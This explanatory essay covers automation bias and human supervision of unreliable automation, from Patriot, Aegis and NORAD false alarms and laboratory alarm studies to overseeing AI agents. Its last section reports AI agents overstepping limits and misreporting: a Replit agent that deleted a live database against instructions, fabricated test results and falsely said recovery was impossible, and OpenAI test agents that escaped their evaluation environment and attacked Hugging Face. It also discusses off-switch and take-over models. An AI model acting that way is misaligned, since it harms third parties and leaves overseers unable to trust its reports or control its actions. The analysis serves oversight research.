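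That practice suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software recognised every missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on only one flight in 10,000, it would label about four friendly aircraft as missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. With 900 real missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one label in 200 would be wrong, and a crew that learned to trust the software in those conditions would be badly prepared for a war with only nine.

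Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. A rule that slowed crews down might have let some of the missiles through. The panel still recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode IV, and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors are attractive because they reduce false alarms without making crews slower to fire at missiles.

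### How the Army and the Navy divided the decision

Patriot and Aegis can both identify a track and fire without a person's approval, though a person can stop them. Both can also leave these steps to the crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis.

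In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode and warned that crews would have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics found that crews were trained in rote drills instead of judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot after the software misidentified the aircraft. Approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has only the software's label, because there is no other evidence to check it against.

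The Navy had several trained sailors help identify each track, and they could identify tracks by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty and advised having as many aircraft as possible look at an unknown contact. But if time was short and the contact gave no correct reply, the crew was to assume it was an enemy.

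Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. This is a fair account of who made the decision, but both services could still favour firing when in doubt, and having a person decide instead of the software changes little if the person has to follow the same rule.

Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis worked correctly on the Vincennes and identified the aircraft as civilian. The recorded climb and transponder code support the first claim better than the second, because a Mode III code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. The comparison also cannot show which service had the safer approach, since the systems faced different threats 15 years apart. It does show that the Patriot crews needed better independent information, while the Vincennes crew needed to read the information it already had.

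### Firing when the track is doubtful

The argument for firing is that a captain who always waits for certainty lets the enemy shoot first, and a missed attacker can destroy the ship and everyone aboard. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew of the Vincennes knew about that attack.

Under the threshold formula, how likely an attack must be to justify firing depends heavily on the harm an attacker would do if not fired on. Suppose an unknown aircraft is either an attacker or an airliner carrying 290 people, and that all lives count equally. If an attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, firing has the lower expected loss only when the aircraft is at least 89% likely to be an attacker. If an attack would sink the ship and kill 350, the threshold is 45%. If a second layer of defence, such as guns and decoys, would stop half of the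 attacks, that threshold would rise from 45% to 62%.

The crew also has to start from a realistic prior. If one in ten aircraft leaving that airfield during a battle is an attacker, reaching the 45% threshold requires evidence about seven times as likely to come from an attacker as from an airliner, and reaching 89% requires evidence about 70 times as likely. A missing reply from unreliable identification equipment can't provide evidence that strong, though a confirmed dive towards the ship might.

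Time to confirm a track is also valuable, but a captain cannot always use all of it. An airliner at 450 mph takes 72 seconds to cover nine miles. Rogers could not safely have waited until the aircraft was overhead, because an attacker might fire from further away, but asking for a second height reading would have taken only ten seconds.

Patriot crews have a stronger case for firing quickly when they face ballistic missiles, because a ballistic missile will not turn away and waiting may remove the chance to hit it. Automatic firing makes sense when many missiles are coming and friendly aircraft are keeping out of the area. When many friendly aircraft are flying in the area, crews need a faster way to confirm a track, and it must be in place before the fighting starts.

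### What famous cases can prove

Inquiries into shoot-downs cover only cases in which a crew fired. If a ship's crew doubts a track and holds fire, and the track turns out to be an airliner, no inquiry is held. We therefore can't tell from these inquiries how often firing is a mistake, or how often holding fire would have been a mistake.

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile warning conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, nearly seven a day. Another 147 conferences considered possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the highest level, which would have brought in the president. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment, though its spokesmen estimated two or three a year. One occurred on 28 May 1980, when screens at two command posts falsely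 showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds and nobody called a conference. It might have been forgotten if the same fault had not returned a week later.

Even a complete record of false alarms would be weak evidence about the probability of a real attack. If 147 possible threats all turn out to be harmless, an analyst can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of such warnings are real. A chance that could be as high as 2% is still far too large for anyone to ignore the next warning, and a peacetime count may not apply in a crisis. The Patriot figures are better in one respect, because they include the number of friendly flights. But the panel's public summary doesn't count the times operators rejected a false label, so it can't show how much their judgement helped.

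Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a decision. If Petrov's 50-50 odds were right, the same decision on the same evidence would have been wrong half the time. Had it been wrong, people would now remember him as the officer who dismissed an attack. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14, few people would have asked why nobody checked its height, though the failure to check would have been the same. Brown took comfort from how the 1979 alarm ended, while Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, found a disturbing "complacency" about such alarms.

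The cases are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often. They show that one cheap chip can put false missiles on several screens, that a crew can misread correct data, and that a person can approve a machine's mistake. The two alarms of June 1980 also allow a rare comparison, because the same fault occurred twice in three days and the command posts dismissed the second alarm much faster.

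To find out which default works better, military commands would have to log every doubtful track, including those crews handled well. Each entry should record what the crew knew and how sure they were before the outcome was clear. Reviewers could then assess the decision without knowing the outcome.

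## How people misjudge unreliable automation, and what corrects it

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the complete log that military commands lack. They can give dozens of people the same unreliable alarm and record whether each response was right. Their experiments show that people both ignore alarms they should act on and follow advice they should reject.

### How false alarms and misses do different damage

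Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, divides dependence on an alarm into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. A drone supervisor complies with an alarm by ordering a landing when it first sounds, and relies on it by doing other work while it is quiet. In Meyer's account, false alarms weaken compliance because the next alarm may be false too, while misses weaken reliance because silence no longer means that all is well.

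Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched its camera picture for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms with a nominal reliability of 60%. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

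| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when pilots were busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s after the failure | 4.5 s after the alarm | 16 s after the alarm | 4.0 s after the alarm |
| Share of gaze on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures still looked at the gauges within about four seconds when it sounded. But they watched the gauges more during quiet periods, which left less attention for the camera picture. Pilots with more false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and then spent several more seconds studying the gauges before they responded. This fits Meyer's distinction, though each group had only about ten pilots and some of the gaze differences were borderline significant.

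The separation was also incomplete. Pilots with more false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm caught nearly every failure. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's experiment on the independence of compliance and reliance gave a clearer result because each imperfect alarm made only one kind of error. According to Schuler's account of the experiment in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found the same asymmetry in response times and in how people set their own cut-offs. One explanation is that everyone notices a false alarm but may not notice a miss.

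Designers who make an alarm more sensitive to avoid misses may lose some of the reliance they hoped to gain, but the change can still be worthwhile. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an alarm watched for approaching aircraft. In the first of two experiments, the alarm made as many misses as false alarms. In the second, it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the more sensitive alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better. Although its false alarms outnumbered its misses, 72% of its alarms were true, because more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting path. A real alarm for a rare danger would have a much larger share of false alarms, so the result may not apply there.

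### What the 70% figure measures

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published an estimate of how unreliable an automated aid can become before people do better without it. According to Schuler, they collected 35 data points from 20 studies of people using automation that diagnoses problems. They compared each result with how well people did the same task by hand, and fitted a line to show how the benefit changed with the aid's reliability. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

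This is surprising, because someone who can freely ignore a poor aid should never do worse with it than without it. Either people kept following aids they should have ignored, or the aids took up attention they needed for the task. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold nearer 75%, note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below the threshold. The 70% figure therefore describes how people typically use aids, and an aid that is right 65% of the time can still provide useful information.

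The figure also doesn't apply in every situation. Reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's results, so other factors made a large difference. One is workload. In the drone simulation, busy pilots with either of the two 60% reliable alarms were far worse at detecting failures than busy pilots with no alarm, but every group detected every failure when they were not busy. Another factor is how accurate people are without help. Someone who is right 55% of the time has much more to gain from an aid that is 65% reliable than someone who is right 95% of the time.

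Reliability can also mislead when faults are rare. The delivery drone's alarm is right on about 95% of flights, yet only 27% of its alarms are true. An alarm that never sounded would be right on 98% of flights. A supervisor can't use the 70% figure without knowing what it is a percentage of.

Schuler's own meta-analysis covers 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. It measures how often people followed or checked the aid, so it doesn't retest the 70% crossover. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, the percentage people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the percentage they checked fell by about 5. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms were true and, for silences, when about 60% were correct.

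Schuler takes the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check when they should. The evidence is thin, because the data on checking come from three articles for alarms and two for silences. When to stop checking also depends on the losses. For the delivery drone, the imperfect second check described earlier cannot change the decision once a fault is more than about 32% likely. A supervisor who kept checking until alarms were 70% likely to be true would delay landings without any benefit.

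### What a chance to check does to the cry-wolf effect

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people that tested whether frequent false alarms still lead people to ignore later alarms when they can check each one first.

The participants acted as operators in a chemical plant. An alarm system checked the quality of containers as they passed, and each person had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it through, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers from 5% to 81%, which changed the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Participants learned these figures before they started. They gained two points for each right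 decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether a miss or a false alarm.

In the first experiment, people could not check the automation. In the second, they could check it by spending about eight seconds looking at data that always gave the right answer. In the fourth, they could make the same check but had a third task to do.

| Alarms that were true | Alarms acted on when nobody could check | Most common response with a check | Most common response with a check and a third task |
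|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | About 30% | Check | Check |
| 50% | About half | Check | Check |
| 70% | Nearly all | Check | Act at once |
| 90% | Nearly all | Act at once | Act at once |

Few people in the first experiment matched their responses to the alarm's accuracy, though the averages make it look as if most did. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, three acted on nearly all, and 16 acted on some and ignored others.

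Ignoring the alarms was often the best choice. A miss and a false alarm caused equal losses, so intervening made sense only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. Acting on only some of the alarms was worse, because people had no way to tell which were real. When 30% of alarms were true, people who did this acted on 47% of all alarms. They would have been right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm. In a real plant, where a miss could be far worse than a false alarm, ignoring every alarm could be disastrous.

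Letting people check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, nobody ignored nearly all the alarms, even when 90% were false. People made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 87% when 90% were true, because they checked the doubtful alarms and trusted the others.

Checking made people more accurate, but it took time. Where half of the alarms or fewer were true, people who could check placed about 19% fewer supply orders than those who couldn't. When 10% of alarms were true, they checked more than was best for their score. A check gained about 0.4 points on average over ignoring the alarm, but it took eight seconds, in which a person could have earned about 1.2 points by ordering supplies, judging by the rate of orders in the first experiment.

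Manzey and colleagues noticed that people accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of missing a bad container, although both errors lost them the same number of points. They suggest that the chemical-plant story made misses feel worse, or that people prefer to err by acting. A simpler reason may be the time needed for checking. The alarm sounded for about 72 of every 100 containers in the group whose alarms were 90% true, compared with 42 in the group whose alarms were 10% true, so checking every alarm would have taken the first group much longer.

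Making the check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds and people did it slightly less, but only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment had a much larger effect. In the group where 10% of alarms were true, people ignored most of them, and three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90%. A supervisor who has a good way to check alarms may therefore still not use it when busy.

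Misses strongly affected reliance when people could check. In the second experiment, when the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, people went from checking none of the silences to about 40%. With the third task, the same drop led them to check only about 9%.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias includes excessive reliance, which is failing to act because no alarm sounded, and excessive compliance, which is acting on bad advice. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

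Good aids can encourage over-trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. But people often start out with too little trust. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified ships with an aid that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. They used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. In a related experiment, the aid's reliability changed partway through, and people reduced their use of the aid more after it got worse than they increased it after it got better.

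Economists at MIT, including Nikhil Agarwal and Alexander Wolitzky, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to an AI's predictions. This was mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they doubted the AI.

The drone's supervisor could make the same mistake. Suppose the alarm sounds, which makes a fault 27% likely, but the map looks normal. If a normal-looking map is twice as likely when the drone has no fault as when it has one, the probability of a fault drops to 16% and the drone should still land. A supervisor who thinks it is ten times as likely will put the probability at 3.5% and let the drone fly on. Telling this supervisor how accurate the alarm is won't help, because the mistake is overestimating how strongly a normal-looking map counts against a fault.

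Experience with AI may change how people respond to its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, people then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In their model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

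Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a move from wariness to overconfidence and then to well-judged use. However, they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the low rate of changes among people with the most background could show either good judgement or stubbornness.

### Cadets and civilians

In 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and had better calibrated trust, meaning that their trust more closely matched the quality of the advice.

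The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians. (The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.) The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the aid was. According to the text, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the aid had reportedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when testing was still under way, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the civilians.

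The cadets may have changed their answers less than the civilians did because they were better at the task. They were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds, while the civilians were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, but someone who is right 77% of the time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often.

The cadets sensibly gave weight to descriptions of how well an aid had been tested, but this doesn't show that they could recognise a bad aid. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the aids described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The groups differed in other ways too, since 72% of the cadets were men, compared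 with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

### Showing how sure the alarm is

An alarm that is only on or off does not show how strong its evidence is. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "conflict", "possible conflict" and silence, so that people can focus on the stronger warnings.

Tests of multi-level alarms have produced mixed results. In a 1988 experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, a four-level alarm helped people only when their other task was hard. The experiment had only six participants, though each completed about 8,000 trials. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a three-level alarm. In their first experiment, pilots using the alarm responded faster when their other task was easy but slower when that task was hard, nearly the reverse of Sorkin's result.

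The alarm in that experiment added little information. Its strongest warning, of a definite conflict, was right 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary alarm, so pilots had almost no reason to treat it differently. A fairer test would use levels that differ widely, such as 95%, 50% and 5%. Likelihood alarms look most promising where no check is possible. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which such alarms significantly improved decisions under those conditions.

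### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Disclosing an aid's reliability seems to help when people can use the number directly. Schuler describes an experiment in which soldiers' equipment marked targets as friendly or unknown. People who knew how likely an "unknown" was to be an enemy relied on the equipment more appropriately than those who didn't. In another study, telling people an alarm's hit rate and how often it correctly stayed silent did not help.

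This is probably because people can't read the chance that an alarm is real directly from its hit rate. A supervisor who knows that the drone's alarm catches 90% of faults still has to combine this with the false-alarm rate and the prior probability of a fault to work out that an alarm has a 27% chance of being real. Even doctors find such calculations hard. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An operator could therefore tell the drone's supervisor that about 18 of every 67 alarms are real.

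In Schuler's experiments, people who were told about an aid's reliability adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who learned from the results of each trial. Telling supervisors about reliability may matter more outside the laboratory, where they may never learn whether an alarm was true. But an old figure can mislead them. If jamming makes the drone's alarm less reliable, a supervisor who still uses the 27% figure will land too many drones.

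### Practising with failures

Practice can teach people how often an aid fails. In Manzey's experiments, each person first handled 100 containers and heard a buzzer after every wrong decision. Their estimates of the alarm's hits, misses and false alarms were then usually close to the truth. But many still acted on a random selection of alarms when ignoring them all would have earned more points. Training therefore also has to teach people how to use the error rate.

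Ordinary practice is unlikely to include rare failures. If an aid fails once in 1,000 uses, about 90% of trainees will see no failure in 100 trials. Trainers can add failures deliberately, and an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that people would remember them. According to Schuler, the aid's errors affected participants' behaviour more strongly than its successes did. As a result, someone who sees five failures in 100 practice trials may come to distrust an aid that fails once in 1,000. Trainers should therefore also tell trainees the real failure rate and have them practise recognising the failure and responding to it.

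### Making people check

Manzey's results most strongly support easy checks, which people used voluntarily. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify advice independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

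Making a check compulsory could stop busy people from skipping it, but someone still needs time to do it. In the group where only 10% of alarms were true, about 2.5 alarms went off each minute, so checking every one would take 20 seconds of each minute with the eight-second check and 35 seconds with the 14-second check. An operator with two other tasks might then rush the checks or neglect the other work. Waymo's cars created a similar problem when they all sent staff requests to confirm dark traffic signals at the same time.

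Forced checks therefore suit only alarms in the middle range, and only when time allows. When people cannot check and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend a firm order to act on every alarm, as airlines require for collision warnings. When people cannot check and more than half of the alarms are true, they recommend automating the response, since people act on nearly all such alarms anyway. Automating the response suits their experiment, in which a miss and a false alarm lost the same number of points. It could be dangerous for an air-defence battery, where a wrong shot may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

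### How a bad link differs from a bad alarm

Most of these experiments varied the aid's accuracy but not the quality of the communication link, so every alarm arrived intact and on time, and every check used current data. The error rate usually stayed constant, so people could learn it. Jamming, however, can raise the error rate within seconds and make errors cluster. The slow adjustments in Hutchinson's experiments suggest that a supervisor would keep trusting or distrusting the reports for some time after their quality changed.

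The findings on reliance are the hardest to apply to a poor communication link. In the laboratory, a silent alarm meant that the aid had detected no problem, rightly or wrongly, but a drone may be silent only because its messages aren't getting through. A supervisor who has learned to trust a good alarm's silence could keep trusting it after the link fails. Displays that show when the last message arrived would help supervisors tell whether silence means that no problem was detected or that the link has failed.

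The aircraft-identification surveys don't show whether losing contact with their team makes people more cautious. In some rounds people read that their team could not reach them, but the researchers used these rounds only as a comparison and gave people no chance to change their answer. To test the effect of lost contact, researchers would have to keep the aid's accuracy constant while delaying, damaging or blocking its messages.

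## Supervising AI agents from incomplete reports

An AI agent that writes software often reports on its own work, whereas a drone's fault alarm has no part in flying the drone. The agent changes the code, runs the tests and writes the summary that its supervisor reads. The supervisor may also have logs of each command the agent ran, but few people have time to read thousands of lines of them.

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, and that after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A supervisor who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data.

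### When the agent reports on itself

Security analysts have traditionally studied software that took no part in the analysis. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that an agent may now help analyse its own behaviour, and that its explanation can sound plausible without matching what produced the result. Reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, have also become less reliable evidence.

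Managers have always relied on summaries from their staff, but Dykstra gives four reasons why relying on an AI agent's reports is different. An employer can question and discipline a colleague who approves a bad change. People produce work at a pace that reviewers can match. Outsiders can steer an agent more easily than a person, by planting instructions in documents it reads. And people often say when they are unsure, while current AI systems write almost equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

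An agent's report that all is well may be weak evidence that it is. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks contain a serious error. The agent reports only 20% of these errors, because the misunderstanding that caused an error usually hides it from the agent too. It also wrongly reports a problem in 2% of sound tasks. If the agent reports a problem, the probability of a serious error is 53%. If it reports that all is well, the probability is still 8.3%, only slightly below 10%. If a separate test caught 80% of errors, with the same rate of false alarms, passing it would lower the probability from 10% to 2.2%.

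A supervisor should therefore take an agent's admission of failure seriously but give its reassurance little weight. A second source of information, which helps to diagnose a drone's fault, is just as useful here if the agent can't control it, as with a set of tests it can't edit. Asking the agent to explain its summary only produces more evidence with the same errors.

### When an agent should wait for permission

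An agent can also ask before it acts. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this choice as the off-switch game, in which an agent can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The human knows whether the action is good and the agent does not, so the agent does best to wait. Real supervisors often lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side sees only part of the situation.

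In the main example, a supervisor wants an agent to delete some files. The supervisor's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the supervisor knows which. The agent has code that works on one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields 0.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
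|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the supervisor has to decide without knowing which code the agent has. On version 1.0 the payoffs average −1, so the supervisor refuses. On version 2.0 they average +2, so the supervisor approves. With these decisions, the average payoff over all four combinations is +1.

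Suppose instead that the agent runs the 1.0 code at once and asks permission only when it has the 2.0 code. The supervisor can then infer from a request that the agent has the 2.0 code, and refuses on version 1.0, where that code would crash the computer, but approves on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4, and no other policy does as well. The supervisor can no longer prevent the harmless failure, but no longer blocks the 1.0 code on version 1.0, where it works.

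This policy works only if a mistake made without approval does little harm. Running the 1.0 code on version 2.0 loses 1 unit. If it lost more than 3, the agent would do better to discard the code than to run it without asking.

A truthful message would be better still. If the agent could tell the supervisor which code it had, the supervisor could approve only the two good combinations. The average would rise to +2, and the supervisor would still make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the agent can pass on everything it has observed, but the supervisor has to be able to believe the message.

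### Who should decide, and why better information can mean fewer requests

Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone without lowering the expected payoff. Even if it doesn't know the whole truth, it can work out what the other side would have decided from the information they share, and do at least as well.

A poor link can give the agent this advantage, because the supervisor may see only a garbled version of what the agent sees. In that case, the model supports letting the agent decide, even though the supervisor is then least able to catch its mistakes. The supervisor should keep a say in the decision if they know something relevant that the agent doesn't, such as why somebody might still need the files.

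A second example shows that giving the supervisor more information can make the agent defer less often. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the supervisor sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best to wait for approval with both codes. The supervisor approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of +1. If the supervisor sees the whole number, the agent does best to run code A immediately and wait only with code B. The supervisor then refuses code B only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.33. It would be 1.17 if the agent still waited with both codes.

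The better-informed supervisor gets a better result but makes fewer of the decisions, so how often an agent asks for permission is a poor measure of how well the supervision works. As with Blackwell's garbling theorem, better information never lowers the best average result the supervisor and agent can achieve together. However, it can lower the result they actually get if the supervisor ignores what the agent's request implies about the code.

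All of this assumes that the agent and the supervisor have the same goals. If training has left the agent with a tendency to run any code it has, the supervisor in the first example would average only +0.5, compared with +1 from a rule that forces the agent to wait. With those payoffs, letting the agent use its judgement is still better unless the chance that it has this tendency is above 60%. If a crash lost 50 units instead of 5, that threshold would drop to 6%. Even a small doubt about an agent's goals can therefore justify making it wait when a mistake would be severe.

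The model also assumes that asking questions takes no time or effort, that the supervisor is perfectly rational and that there is only one decision to make. The queue of requests from Waymo's cars shows how the first assumption can fail. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

### When to take back control

An agent may work for hours, and one mistake can lead to another. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misdiagnose the confusing result. Yan and colleagues ask when a person should take over from such an agent and when to hand the work back.

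One model treats errors as a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.2 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 1 an hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. Just after an error the rate is 1.2 an hour, six times the normal rate. If no more errors follow, it falls to 0.45 after one hour and 0.26 after two. The supervisor therefore has most reason to take over straight after an error, and less as time passes without another.

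To test whether real errors cluster like this, Yan and colleagues used logs of coding agents working on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They labelled errors in 163 sessions and tested their models on 78 sessions that they hadn't used to fit the models, which contained 52 errors. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown where it was. It later reported that a setup step was missing, but the code it had inspected contained that step.

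A model that used the history of errors predicted the timing of new ones better than a model without it. The gain was 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which averages to about a 21% higher likelihood for each of the 52 errors. Using the error history also improved predictions on a second dataset of 950 runs of agents on test tasks.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary, because their labels are provisional and they had already explored different versions of the model. Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since some tasks may be harder and have errors throughout. A supervisor can treat a recent error as a warning in either case, but correcting it will prevent later errors only if it would have helped cause them.

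The proposed policy uses the project's quality, the record of errors and who is currently in control to decide how urgently to switch between the agent and a person. It also sets how much effort the person spends on checking. The switch happens at a random time. At a rate of two an hour, for example, the average wait is 30 minutes, with a 14% chance of waiting more than an hour. Yan and colleagues note that this kind of switch cannot replace an emergency stop.

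The policy was trained in a simulator and scored on the project's benefits minus the costs of work, supervision, risk and handovers. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switches, using only the number of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | — |
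| Person always in control | — | −96.0 |

The policy that used the timing of errors did better than leaving either the person or the system in control throughout. But when the person started in control, the policy that did not use timing did worse than never handing over. Switching control on poor information can therefore be worse than not switching.

The best amount of human control varied widely. With the agent starting in control, the share of time the person was in control rose from 0.9% to 74% when the researchers tripled the strength of error clustering. That share fell from 76% to 14% when they raised the fixed cost of human work from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it. The average number of errors per run rose from 5.1 to 6.2 with the same change in cost. These results come from a simulator in which each error makes further errors more likely and checking weakens that effect,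 so they cannot show that checking would work as well on real agents.

The policy also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. Yan and colleagues expect that delays would let errors build up before anyone took over, and that steady supervision might then be more useful than waiting for a warning. In the invented example above, 94% of the extra risk from an error is gone after two hours. A supervisor who learns of the error only then would take over too late to prevent most of the further errors it caused.

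### How late OpenAI learned of its agents' attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop |
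| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

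OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Its report dates this to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives 16 July.

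The connection depended on records outside OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's account also changed as evidence came in. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's first notice reported limited access to internal data, a reconstruction on 27 July added much more detail, and a correction on 30 July addressed which outside parties had been involved.

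Slow detection was only part of the problem, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Staff investigated it and let the run continue, in effect defaulting to trust. If a break-in at another company is 1,000 times as bad as stopping an evaluation needlessly, staff should intervene once the chance of a break-in exceeds about 0.1%. By that standard, they should have stopped the run. This is easier to see afterwards, and a fair judgement would also count similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

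Stopping on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, though. OpenAI stepped in on 5 July, made repairs and restarted the evaluations two days later, but the agents then got out through a different flaw. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised the significance of the agents' communication with one another. A pause gives staff time to find the cause, but little protection if they restart the system before finding it.

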